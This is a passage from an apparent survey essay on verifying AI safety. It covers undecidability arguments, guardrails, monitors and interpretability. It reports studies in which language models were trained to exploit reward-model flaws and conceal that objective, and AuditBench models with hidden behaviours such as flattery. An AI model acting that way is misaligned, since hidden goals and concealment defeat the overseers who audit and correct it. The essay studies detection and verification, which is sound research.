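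One commenter replied that Dickson was objecting to a proposal nobody had made. Dalrymple and colleagues mention DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, and checking a sequence against a list of known ones doesn't require simulating a body. The commenter is right about that example. But the same paper also proposes an AI system that verifies whether a sequence's risk of harmful applications stays below a bound. That requires predicting what unfamiliar sequences do, so Dickson's objection applies to it, even if the prediction needn't be as detailed as a full simulation.

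In *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used testing tool for Python, objects that guaranteed safe AI hasn't solved the problem but has "just moved it around a bit", because someone must now show that the world model matches reality. He would rather people list specific dangers and ask why each would or wouldn't occur. He also thinks even small language models have far too many weights to verify, though this objection doesn't apply to a verifier that checks only outputs.

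Dalrymple and colleagues had already answered that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. This is an advantage because regulators and outside experts can then challenge them. But writing an assumption down doesn't make it more likely to be true, and people may trust a proof more than its assumptions justify.

Hatfield-Dodds wants formal verification to be one method among several, and Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend a mix of methods that includes testing. Both favour using AI to write verified software. They disagree mainly about whether guarantees can extend to what a general-purpose system does to people.

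### Checks that need no full specification

Some useful properties can be stated without defining deception or harm. Dalrymple and colleagues list computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, and AI chips that work only in a certain place or for a limited time. These limits apply whatever goals the AI system has learned, much as a program can't delete files if its language has no instruction for doing so. However, a proof about the login software doesn't stop a chatbot from persuading someone to hand over a password.

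Another option is to search for bad goals without formally defining them. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in *reward models*, networks that score a model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 such flaws, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit most of these flaws and not to reveal its objective. The model also exploited flaws that appeared only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just a list of habits.

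Four teams had three days to investigate the model without knowing its objective. Three of them had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. They searched the data, probed the model's behaviour, and used a tool that splits the network's internal activity into patterns people can try to label. The fourth team could only send the model messages and did not find the objective.

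With four teams, the comparison can't separate the effect of access from that of skill. The test was also easier than a real audit because the training data contained documents that described the flaws in plain English. An objective that arose by accident would leave no such documents. The researchers could score the teams because they knew the answer, but an auditor who finds nothing in an ordinary model can't tell whether there was anything to find.

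AuditBench, published in 2026, extends this approach to 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country. The models don't disclose these behaviours when asked. An AI agent investigated the models with various sets of tools, and it did best with tools that generate varied prompts for the model rather than tools that examine its internals. Behaviours learned from descriptions in documents were easier to detect than those learned from examples, and further training against disclosure made behaviours harder to detect. Here too, the researchers had planted every behaviour the agent was looking for.

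### Could deviance reveal a bad goal?

The method of Engler and colleagues finds faults without a specification. They compare it to catching a liar by cross-checking witnesses. An auditor could apply it to a model by asking the same question in many settings, such as with and without a hint that someone is monitoring the model, and looking for contradictions. If two answers conflict, at least one is wrong, but the conflict may come from chance or confusion rather than deception. A model that lies consistently would also pass the test.

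Counting exceptions is also less reliable for a model because its answers all come from the same weights. When 999 calls in Linux follow a rule, many programmers have made that choice, so their agreement is evidence that the rule is right. But if training has taught a model to flatter people, most of its answers will be flattering, and the method would flag the rare honest one. Comparing models from different companies would help a little, though these models share much of their training data and may share its faults.

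Engler and colleagues could also examine every place where Linux called a function, including code that never ran in testing. An auditor who samples a model's answers sees only the situations someone thought to try. If a model deceives people on one prompt in a million, a random sample of 1,000 prompts has about a 0.1% chance of including such a prompt. Applying the method to the model's weights could avoid this limit, but would first require finding parts of the network that recur and can be compared, as function calls can.

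## Undecidability arguments about AI, 2016 to 2026

Since 2016 several researchers have argued that nobody can verify the safety of an advanced AI system because the question is undecidable. Most assume a precise definition of harm or alignment and argue that verification would be impossible even then.

### Containing a superintelligence

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues consider a machine far more intelligent than any person. It runs a program R on an input D, the state of the world, and acts on the result. They call the machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever it would harm people and lets it act otherwise. The controller therefore needs a function `Harm(R, D)` that always correctly computes whether running R on D will harm people.

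To show that no such function exists, they use this program:

```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    run T on I
    HarmHumans()
```

Here T is any Turing machine, isolated from the outside world, and `HarmHumans` is an explicit harmful operation. As with `suspect`, the program does harm exactly when T halts on I, so a perfect `Harm` would decide the halting problem. The argument correctly rules out a checker that is right about every program and every input.

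To apply this to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that R can simulate any Turing machine, that D can include any input to that machine, and that R's language contains `HarmHumans`. They conclude that containment is incomputable. But a machine that can simulate any program doesn't have to do so, or to harm anyone afterwards. Their definition also requires the controller to permit every harmless action. A controller that blocked whatever it couldn't prove harmless would not meet this definition, but it would still keep people safe.

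"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" addresses the objection that engineers verify programs all the time. It argues that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling, whereas a superintelligence would be written in a Turing-complete language and take the state of the world as its input. Astrée verified flight-control software written in C, so the language is not the obstacle, but the open-ended input is a more serious problem.

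In the abstract of the journal version, Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) called "total containment" impossible. The press made the claim sound broader. For example, the Max Planck Society titled its piece *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*.

### Particular programs and a faulty adder

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, points out that we want to verify particular programs, not arbitrary ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict.

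CSER adds that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. That may be true, but nobody can currently predict the outcome of some short programs that weren't designed to be unpredictable, such as the Collatz loop. CSER also accepts that complex AI systems may be unpredictable in practice and have unintended consequences.

A commenter in an online discussion objected that the argument from Rice's theorem proves too much. "Adds two numbers" is also a non-trivial semantic property, so the same reasoning would show that nobody can build a reliable calculator. The commenter gave a program much like this one, where `a` and `b` are whole numbers from 0 upwards and M is any Turing machine:

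```
add(a, b):
    run M for a steps
    if M has halted: return a + b - 1
    otherwise: return a + b
```

The program adds correctly if and only if M never halts, so no algorithm can sort all programs of this kind into correct and incorrect ones. But someone who builds a calculator can avoid the problem by writing `return a + b`.

This comparison is less useful for a trained network. The network is one particular program, so Rice's theorem doesn't rule out a proof about it, but its developers start without the reasoning that would make a proof easier to find.

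Some researchers treat Rice's theorem as a general barrier to verification. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey by Brcic and Yampolskiy, lists "unverifiability" as a corollary of the theorem and includes the verification of mathematical proofs. But the theorem doesn't limit the checking of a given formal proof, which Rocq does mechanically. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) concludes that the theorem cannot in general settle whether an arbitrary machine has traits such as being intelligent, contained or moral. The theorem covers only properties of the function a program computes, and whether a machine is contained, for example, also depends on its surroundings. A trait the theorem doesn't cover may still be undecidable for another reason.

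### Building only from parts that halt

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept that no verifier works for arbitrary AI systems and propose building systems that are easier to verify. They assume a *judge*, a program J(i, o) that returns "true" if output o is acceptable for input i. The judge must accept at least one output for every input and reject at least one input-output pair. A model is aligned if the judge accepts its output on every input.

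The impossibility proof applies the usual proof of Rice's theorem to this property, using a model that simulates an arbitrary machine and then behaves acceptably.

To avoid this, Melo and colleagues propose starting with a finite set of parts that provably have the desired property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. Their main example is halting. Each layer of a neural network always finishes, so any network with finitely many layers also halts. If the network's input has L bits, alignment is decidable, because one could run the network on all 2^L inputs and give each output to the judge, but this is far too slow for realistic inputs.

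Halting is easy to preserve when parts are run in sequence, because one finite computation followed by another is still finite. Other properties are harder to preserve. Suppose the judge accepts any output that differs from the input by at most 1. A part that adds 1 passes, but two in a row add 2 and fail. For a general AI system, designers would need parts that stay harmless in every permitted combination and are still useful. Additions, multiplications and ReLUs don't have this property, because people can build harmful networks from them.

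Melo and colleagues also claim that once a system is sure to halt, its other properties become decidable. This is true if its inputs have a fixed size, but not in general. The faulty adder always halts, yet no algorithm can tell for every M whether it adds correctly.

Melo and colleagues' more practical design runs the judge on every output and replaces any it rejects with one it accepts. If the model and the judge both halt, the combined system always satisfies the judge, so designers avoid the undecidable problem of verifying the model. They must still define what the judge accepts, which Melo and colleagues say is the main difficulty in practice.

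### A proof about guardrails

*Guardrails* are the filters and rules meant to stop an AI system from answering forbidden requests. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) claims to prove that no set of guardrails can be fully robust. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Vassilev works, said in its announcement that there will always be some prompt that makes an AI system disregard its rules (*NIST Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model*, EIN Presswire).

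The proof uses Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, and the theorem covers all proof checkers. The proof concerns the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits", where x is one of infinitely many forbidden prompts. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true for all but finitely many x.

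Suppose a checker could confirm this statement for some large n and at least one x. Then a program could search through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and output the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof. This program consists of a fixed part and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits, so for large n it is much shorter than n bits. But according to the accepted proof, no program this short can output that prompt. This is a contradiction, so for large n the checker can never confirm the statement, even where it is true.

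Vassilev's argument is about how far a prompt can be compressed, not whether it is harmful. For example, a guardrail that blocks every prompt except "What time is it?" forbids infinitely many prompts. By Chaitin's theorem, no sound checker can prove that any of them needs a very long program to generate it, but the guardrail still blocks all of them. Vassilev defines his set to include only prompts that the policy already blocks, so his proof doesn't show that some harmful prompt evades every policy.

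Vassilev also gives a version for prompts of limited length. In that version, the statement may be false for every forbidden prompt, and he counts the checker's failure to confirm it as a case of the theorem. But the theorem was supposed to be about true statements that the checker cannot confirm.

Vassilev recommends searching constantly for new attacks, updating guardrails and limiting the damage when they fail. This advice is sensible even without the proof, since attackers have often found ways past guardrails.

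### Broader claims in 2026

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no verifier can be sound, fast and able to approve every aligned system. The computational part of the argument relies on Katz and colleagues' NP-completeness result for ReLU networks and on Rice's theorem for Turing-complete systems. Agarwal cites proofs that transformers are Turing-complete under certain conditions, but notes that deployed language models don't meet these conditions because they have limited numerical precision and a fixed *context window*, the amount of text a model can process at once. For these models, Agarwal relies on NP-hardness rather than undecidability.

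The other part is a statistical argument. A fast verifier can test only finitely many inputs, and two systems may agree on all of them but differ elsewhere. Agarwal's example is a classifier that returns 1 if its input, a number from 0 to 1, is above a threshold. It counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. Classifiers with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values, so a verifier that tests no input there can't tell them apart. But a verifier that reads the program can check the threshold directly. The argument applies to almost any kind of system, but only to verifiers that test its behaviour from outside. It doesn't apply to interval analysis, which covers infinitely many inputs in one run.

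Agarwal also trained a network with 32 ReLU units to return at least 0.5 everywhere in a square region of inputs. Interval analysis proved this for boxes covering up to 49% of the region, but not for larger ones. Agarwal presents the failure on larger boxes as confirmation of the theory, but loose interval bounds could explain it. The network may also violate the property somewhere, since its accuracy on a grid of test points was only 95%. Complete verifiers handle networks with 300 such units in under two minutes, so they could probably determine whether the property holds.

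Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, applies Rice's theorem to all Turing machines and then argues that finite memory does not avoid undecidability. Replying to Melo and colleagues, Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can verify any one finite system, though the search may be infeasible. But a system that modifies itself may pass through many finite configurations, and Gumbau Mezquita argues that a lasting guarantee must cover all of them, which Trakhtenbrot's theorem of 1950 rules out.

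Trakhtenbrot's theorem states that no algorithm can decide, for every logical sentence, whether it is true in all finite structures. For any Turing machine, one can write a sentence that describes a complete halting run as a finite grid of times and tape squares. Some finite grid fits this description if and only if the machine halts. An algorithm that could decide whether the negation of this sentence is true in all finite structures would therefore solve the halting problem.

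The theorem covers all sentences, but an engineer needs to prove only the ones that matter for a particular system. Such a proof can hold for structures of every size. For example, a short proof by induction shows that, for every n, n procedures never raise the running total from the discussion of compositional analysis above 100n.

Gumbau Mezquita also considers a rule that turns each version of a program into the next. If the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe, then under some further conditions no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the update leaves its safety status unchanged. This result applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping that status. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a lasting certificate is possible only for a system that eventually stops changing what it computes.

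A small example shows that this doesn't follow. Suppose a program is safe if it always returns a number from 0 to 9. Suppose also that the update rule changes outputs of 0 to 1, 1 to 0 and 5 to 50, and leaves other outputs unchanged. A program that always returns 5 becomes unsafe after one update. But a program that always returns 0 will switch between 0 and 1 with each update, so it never stops changing and is provably always safe.

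Gumbau Mezquita further argues that any adequate supervisor of a general AI system must be equally general, and therefore unverifiable too. Yet Rocq is far simpler than Claude and can check the proofs that Claude writes. Gumbau Mezquita considers requiring a proof before each action, but objects that the system would have to forgo safe actions whose proofs are too complex. This is a real drawback, but it is the familiar problem of false alarms and does not make verification impossible.

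The position paper *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites Agarwal in arguing that general guarantees are infeasible. But Großmann adds that these are worst-case results, which don't make every restricted system hard to verify. The paper also cites a proof that verifying even simple properties of one idealised class of transformers is EXPSPACE-complete, which means the problem is decidable but the memory required can grow exponentially in the worst case. Großmann's other arguments, such as that human values conflict and change, don't depend on computability.

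### From one pass to an agent

A single pass through a network takes a fixed number of steps on an input of fixed size, so any question about its output is decidable if a judge can answer it case by case. A chatbot runs the network in a loop, adding one token at a time until the model produces an end marker. The model might never produce one, so developers make the system stop after a fixed number of tokens, as Melo and colleagues note.

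Even without this limit, a model with a fixed context window and no other memory has only finitely many possible states, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 1,000, there are about 10^5000 different full windows, too many for anyone to check.

An *agent* is a model in a loop that can also use tools, for example to save files and run code. It can execute any program that fits in memory. Suppose a user asks an obedient agent to run M on x and, when it finishes, delete all files. This request is `suspect` in plain English, and the agent deletes the files if and only if M halts on x. If we treat memory as unlimited, no algorithm can predict the outcome for every request of this kind. CSER suggests that designers could build an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines, but a coding agent would be much less useful if it couldn't run new code.

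Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps, which makes its behaviour decidable again. They give 2^80 as an example of a tractable limit, but a computer checking a billion cases per second would take about 38 million years to check that many.

### One system in an open environment

The agent example also weakens CSER's reply. `HaltHarm` is a particular program too, and the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues varies only its input. A developer with one fixed agent therefore still has to answer a question about every input the world might send the agent. The agent's actions affect what it receives next, so nobody can list those inputs in advance.

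This is the strongest argument that undecidability is relevant, but it concerns predicting what the agent will do on each input. A safety guarantee requires a proof that no input leads to the forbidden act. For one fixed agent, that is a single statement, which may have a short proof or a short refutation. The obedient agent is unsafe because someone can ask it to delete the files. If engineers seal it off from the files, it can still run any program, but they can prove, without working out which programs halt, that it will never delete the files.

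Another option is to let the agent run and block each attempted deletion. Großmann cites Alfonseca and colleagues as showing that monitors can't decide at run time whether an action will cause harm, but their proof is about predicting harm before it happens. A monitor could let `HaltHarm` run and block the call to `HarmHumans` if the program reached it.

Real harmful actions don't come with such labels. An agent may send another computer a program that causes damage there much later, or split dangerous instructions into ten messages that a judge would accept individually. Sealing off the files works whatever the environment sends to the agent, but engineers can't seal off harmful advice this way because it reaches people through the same channel as useful advice.

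## What reverse engineering has found in trained networks

A proof about a particular network may exist and may even be short, but someone has to find it. Finding a proof is often feasible for ordinary code because such code repeats familiar patterns and consists of named parts that exchange little information. Mechanistic interpretability researchers have looked for similar structure in trained networks and found a good deal of it in small ones, though rarely enough to explain everything a network does.

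### Networks as compiled programs

A compiler turns source code into a *binary*, a long list of numeric instructions without comments and usually without variable names. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares a trained network to a binary. The weights correspond to the instructions, the architecture to the processor that runs them, and the *activations* (the numbers the network computes on the way from input to output) to the contents of memory. A program has too many possible inputs to test them all, but people can still reverse engineer it because its code is a finite description of what it does on every input. A network's weights are also a finite description of what the network does on every input.

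To understand `y = x + 5`, a reader has to know what `x` and `y` stand for. Someone studying a binary must work out which pieces of memory hold which variables. This is often easy, since most bytes hold a single thing. In a network, the counterpart of a variable is a *feature*, a property of the input that the activations represent, such as the presence of a curve in an image. Olah considers finding features more important than finding modules. He writes that a program written as one giant function might be difficult to understand, but one whose memory didn't divide into meaningful variables "seems terrifying".

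*Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda's notes on a call with the reverse engineer Itay Yona, describes how experts approach a binary. They look for the part they care about, often by searching for telltale patterns, and rarely try to recover the whole program. For example, a block of floating-point multiplications in code that handles images is probably decompressing a picture. Experts also run the program. To find where Photoshop checks its serial number, they can enter a wrong number, pause the program when it displays the error message, and see which code triggered the message. Interpretability researchers likewise use static analysis when they read the weights and dynamic analysis when they record activations on chosen inputs.

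One big difference, according to the notes, is that software represents its inputs in standard ways, so an expert knows roughly what an image looks like in memory, while finding the representation in a network takes a lot of effort. Yona also recommends thinking like the programmer and asking how they could reasonably have written the code. That helps less with a network, because gradient descent doesn't select for methods that a person would find reasonable.

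How much of a program someone must understand also depends on their aim. A person can bypass Photoshop's serial-number check while ignoring the rest of the program, but proving that a program never does something requires accounting for every part that might do it.

### A network that adds on a circle

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known success, a small transformer trained to add modulo 113. Given two numbers from 0 to 112, it had to output the remainder when their sum is divided by 113, so 100 and 20 give 7. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it only memorised these pairs, but after about 10,000 passes through them it also got nearly all the others right.

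From the weights, Nanda and colleagues worked out that the network turns each number into an angle. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the angle 360° × k × a / 113. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and a full turn has no effect, which takes care of the remainder. The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle and combines them with identities from school trigonometry, such as

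```
cos(A + B) = cos(A)*cos(B) - sin(A)*sin(B)
```

It then scores every possible answer c by the cosine of the angle for a + b − c. The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for the others. With only one frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high. At frequency 14, an answer too small by 8 gives an angle of 360° × 112/113, nearly a full turn, and scores 0.998. The network therefore uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and the answer off by 8 scores about 1.4.

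This formula explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores, and the formula's scores had a lower error on unseen pairs than the network's own. Removing the five frequencies from the network reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly.

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric method in an image generator trained to add numbers shown as pictures. This is some evidence that trained networks repeat patterns, as programmers do. But *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that networks without attention can add by a method that doesn't use these trigonometric identities. So researchers who search a network for known patterns can't assume that each task has only one.

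Modular addition is also an unusually favourable case. Mathematicians understand the task completely, and the researchers could check the network on every possible input.

### Conflicting explanations of the same task

A slightly harder task has already led to disagreement. Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, and a network can learn to take two of these rearrangements and output the single one that has the same effect as doing both in sequence. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explained such networks with a generalisation of the method for modular addition, in which matrices replace angles. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) concluded instead that the same kind of network sorts the rearrangements into *cosets*, which are equal-sized families of related rearrangements. The paper warned that a proposed mechanism is only a theory until it has been tested thoroughly,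 and the researchers became confident in theirs only after altering the network in experiments.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) argue that neither account is complete. They found structure that both accounts had overlooked, and they tested the explanations with compact proofs of the networks' accuracy. They could not get a useful bound from the two earlier explanations alone. With the new one, they proved that 45% of the networks they trained were at least 95% accurate, three times faster than by running each network on all 14,400 inputs. For the other 55%, either the explanation doesn't fit or the proof's approximations are too loose.

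An explanation of a neural network can agree with experiments and still leave out too much to support a proof. This is a concern for larger networks, where nobody can try all the inputs and researchers don't know the mathematics of the task in advance.

### Do the weights form clusters?

Compositional analysis needs parts with limited interaction. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) tested whether networks have such parts, without trying to explain what the parts do. They treated each unit (or, in image networks, each group of units called a channel) as a point, and each weight as a connection whose strength is the size of the weight. An algorithm divided the points into 12 clusters, keeping the connections between clusters as weak as it could. For comparison, the researchers shuffled the weights within each layer and ran the algorithm again.

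The table shows roughly what share of a cluster's connection strength leads outside it, calculated from their results. *Pruned* means the researchers removed the smallest 90% of the weights.

| Network | As trained | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, large image classifier | 65.0% | 68.4% |
| ResNet-50, large image classifier | 34.4% | 34.9% |
| Inception-V3, large image classifier | 24.2% | 24.5% |
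| Fully connected digit classifier, pruned | 74.0% | 76.5% |
| Convolutional digit classifier, pruned | 87.2% | 83.6% |

Each of the six large classifiers in the study was more clustered than almost all of its 100 shuffled versions, so the effect is probably real, though small. ResNet-50 and Inception-V3 had much better separated clusters than VGG-16, but so did their shuffled versions, which suggests that most of the separation comes from the architecture rather than training. The pruned convolutional digit classifiers were less clustered than their shuffled versions.

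If 65% of a part's connections lead outside it, a summary of that part would have to describe a lot of interaction with other parts, whereas a procedure in ordinary code often exchanges only two or three values with its caller.

Clusters also don't have to correspond to separate tasks. Filan and colleagues trained some networks on images of random noise with random labels, and those that memorised the labels were about as clustered as networks trained on real images. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) similarly cautions that modularity in graph theory differs from modularity in engineering. But *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) disabled clusters and generated images that strongly activate them, and found some evidence that clusters specialise.

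Developers can encourage clusters by starting training from weights already arranged in groups. When Filan and colleagues did this, the outside share for the pruned, fully connected digit classifier fell to about 48%, with no loss of accuracy. The method had little effect on convolutional networks.

### Several features in one neuron

The right parts for understanding a network may not be groups of neurons. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) lists how to divide a network into more interpretable parts as an open problem. One difficulty is that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A possible cause is *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing each feature with a combination of neurons.

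Here is how two neurons can store three features:

```
          neuron 1   neuron 2
cat          1.0       0.00
car         -0.5       0.87
rain        -0.5      -0.87
```

To test for a feature, a later unit multiplies the two activations by the numbers in that feature's row, adds the products and applies a ReLU. If the input contains only a cat, the activations are 1 and 0. The test for "cat" gives 1, and the tests for "car" and "rain" give -0.5, which the ReLU turns into 0. If a cat and a car occur together, both tests give only about 0.5. The scheme saves a neuron and works well if features rarely occur together.

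An analyst can't interpret either neuron by itself. An activation of -0.5 in neuron 1 could indicate a car or rain. A comparable binary would spread each variable over several bytes and use each byte for several variables. An obfuscator might do this on purpose, but a network may do it because it has more things to represent than neurons.

### Training networks to be readable

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to prevent superposition by forcing most of a network's weights to be zero. They trained small transformers on Python code, and in the sparsest ones about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a string. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could without hurting performance. The remaining part, called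 a *circuit*, was on average about 16 times smaller than the circuits from ordinary, *dense* networks that predict code equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects both kinds of quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, which determines the closing mark. The circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, including these nine, so Gao and colleagues hope that researchers could find such a circuit from the weights without knowing the task.

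Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It calculates how deeply the lists are nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues realised that a very long list would dilute this average, and the full model did make mistakes on long nested lists, as did dense models of similar ability. They had therefore used the explanation to predict errors on inputs that played no part in finding the explanation. But the six main channels in this circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and components that the simplified explanation leaves out have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without knowing the task.

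Gao and colleagues explained only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. Even in these sparse models, features are sometimes spread over several neurons that also do other things. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, so the researchers don't expect anyone to build a leading model this way. They have begun training sparse models to imitate dense ones, and in two small tests, changing a feature in the sparse model showed them how to change the dense model's output.

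A circuit explains what some weights do in one task, but the same weights may do other things elsewhere. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) therefore examines single weights across all kinds of text. The researchers set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters, such as "after an opening quotation mark". A rule passed if the positions it covered accounted for at least 75% of the weight's effect on the model's error and the other positions accounted for at most 25%. Rules that covered more than half the text were excluded.

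The table gives the share of nonzero weights with a rule that passed. The first two models are sparse and the last two dense.

| Model | On the text used to write the rule | On new text | Reliably, over ten new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

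Sparse training clearly helps. But the strictest test eliminated more than half of the explanations for the sparse models and nearly all of those for the dense ones, so a convincing description of a few examples is weak evidence. The test may understate the amount of structure, since many weights have effects too small to measure reliably. Among the sparse models' more important weights, about a quarter had explanations that passed. In a dense model, single weights may also be the wrong thing to explain if each feature is spread over many neurons. Even a rule that passes describes only when a weight matters, not what the network uses it to compute.

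### Tracing a large model one prompt at a time

In 2025 Anthropic applied a different method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its commercial models. The researchers trained a second, more readable network to imitate parts of the model, then drew an *attribution graph*, a diagram of how that network's features influenced each other and the output on one prompt. When the model was asked to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph had a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

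Anthropic's researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That is impressive for a model of this size, but the researchers chose the prompts and judged for themselves what counted as satisfying.

Gao and colleagues point out that the graphs don't fully explain why an attention head attends to one word and not another. The connections between features also become noisy when researchers describe them for all prompts at once, so each prompt needs its own graph. An attribution graph is therefore closer to a debugger's record of one run than to source code. It can show that the model used an unexpected method on this prompt, but it can't rule out that the model will use another method on the next. Because the graph describes a network trained to imitate the model, some of what it shows may come from the imitation.

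### Hard cases with a few hundred weights

*AlgZoo* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a collection of small networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple task. ARC counts an explanation of a network as good if it lets someone estimate the network's accuracy from the weights, without running examples, at least as precisely as they could by running examples with the same amount of computation. Its stricter test for full understanding is, roughly, that nothing about the network's accuracy remains a coincidence, apart from what training had to select for.

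The networks that ARC has studied longest read a list of numbers one at a time and give the position of the second largest. With two numbers, this means finding the smaller one. ARC fully understands a network with 10 parameters that does this. Its method is close to the following program, which ARC obtained by replacing the trained weights with 1 and -1:

```
p = ReLU(x0)                 # x0 is the first number
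q = ReLU(-x0)
r = ReLU(q - p + x1)         # equals ReLU(x1 - x0)
s = ReLU(p - q - x1)         # equals ReLU(x0 - x1)
score = r - s                # equals x1 - x0
```

If the score is positive, the first number is the smaller one. This program is always right. The trained weights use the same method but don't cancel perfectly, so the network is wrong in about one in 13,000 cases. ARC could calculate this error rate from the weights.

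For lists of three numbers, ARC believes it more or less understands a network with 32 parameters. For lists of ten, it studied a network with 432 parameters that is right 95.3% of the time, but could not explain it. The network has 16 neurons that it updates after each number, and ARC worked out roughly what five of them do. One, for example, stores the largest of the numbers before the most recent one. Most of the other 11 have many more connections, and the errors in ARC's approximate descriptions grow as the neurons get more complex. ARC also built a 22-neuron network by hand that is right 99% of the time, but this didn't reveal the trained network's method, because ARC couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to neurons in the hand-built one.

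In an August 2026 talk, Hilton (2026), in *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, still described such networks as "remarkably challenging to fully interpret".

This is the strongest evidence against the hope that trained networks are like ordinary code underneath, since large language models have at least millions of times as many parameters. But ARC's standard is much higher than the standard for program analysis. Astrée proved that certain errors never occur in the Airbus software, without explaining how the software flies a plane. On a list of ten numbers, the 432-parameter network uses 160 ReLUs, about half as many as each collision-avoidance network that verifiers now handle in under two minutes. So a verifier could probably prove some properties of this network for a limited range of inputs, without anyone understanding it. However, verifiers that don't use explanations scale poorly to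 larger networks, and explanations were supposed to help with that.

### Ordinary code, obfuscated code and trained networks

The table compares the three on the features that help or hinder analysis. "Measured" means someone has tested the point on at least some examples. "By construction" means the point follows from how people build the code or the network. The remaining entries are judgements.

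| Feature | Ordinary code | Obfuscated code | Trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated patterns | Many (measured) | Varies with the obfuscator (judgement) | Some in small networks (measured); unclear in large ones |
| Separable parts | Usually good enough for compositional tools (measured) | Often merged or scattered (by construction) | Weak clusters in image networks (measured) |
| Names and types | Names, and types in many languages (by construction) | Names often removed or misleading (by construction) | None for learned features (by construction) |
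| Author who wants to be read | Usually (judgement, with some support from experiments) | No (by construction) | No author of the weights (by construction) |
| Author who wants not to be read | Rarely (judgement) | Yes (by construction) | None in ordinary training (judgement) |
| Full access for experiments | Usually, for the developer (judgement) | Partial, since malware can detect tests (judgement) | Yes, for whoever has the weights (by construction) |

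The measurements in different columns aren't directly comparable. Researchers measured repetition in source code on millions of lines from real projects, while the evidence for repetition in networks comes mainly from a few toy tasks. Nobody has measured the share of connections between procedures in a way that is comparable to the 65% for VGG-16. The entry on separable parts comes from image classifiers, and Filan and colleagues left open whether it holds for other kinds of networks.

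Trained networks look more like obfuscated code than ordinary code because they lack meaningful names, types and easily separable parts. But nobody has chosen their weights to defeat a particular analysis, so a method that works on one network has a fair chance of working on others. For example, Nanda and colleagues found broadly the same mechanism when they changed the number of layers, the modulus and the amount of training data.

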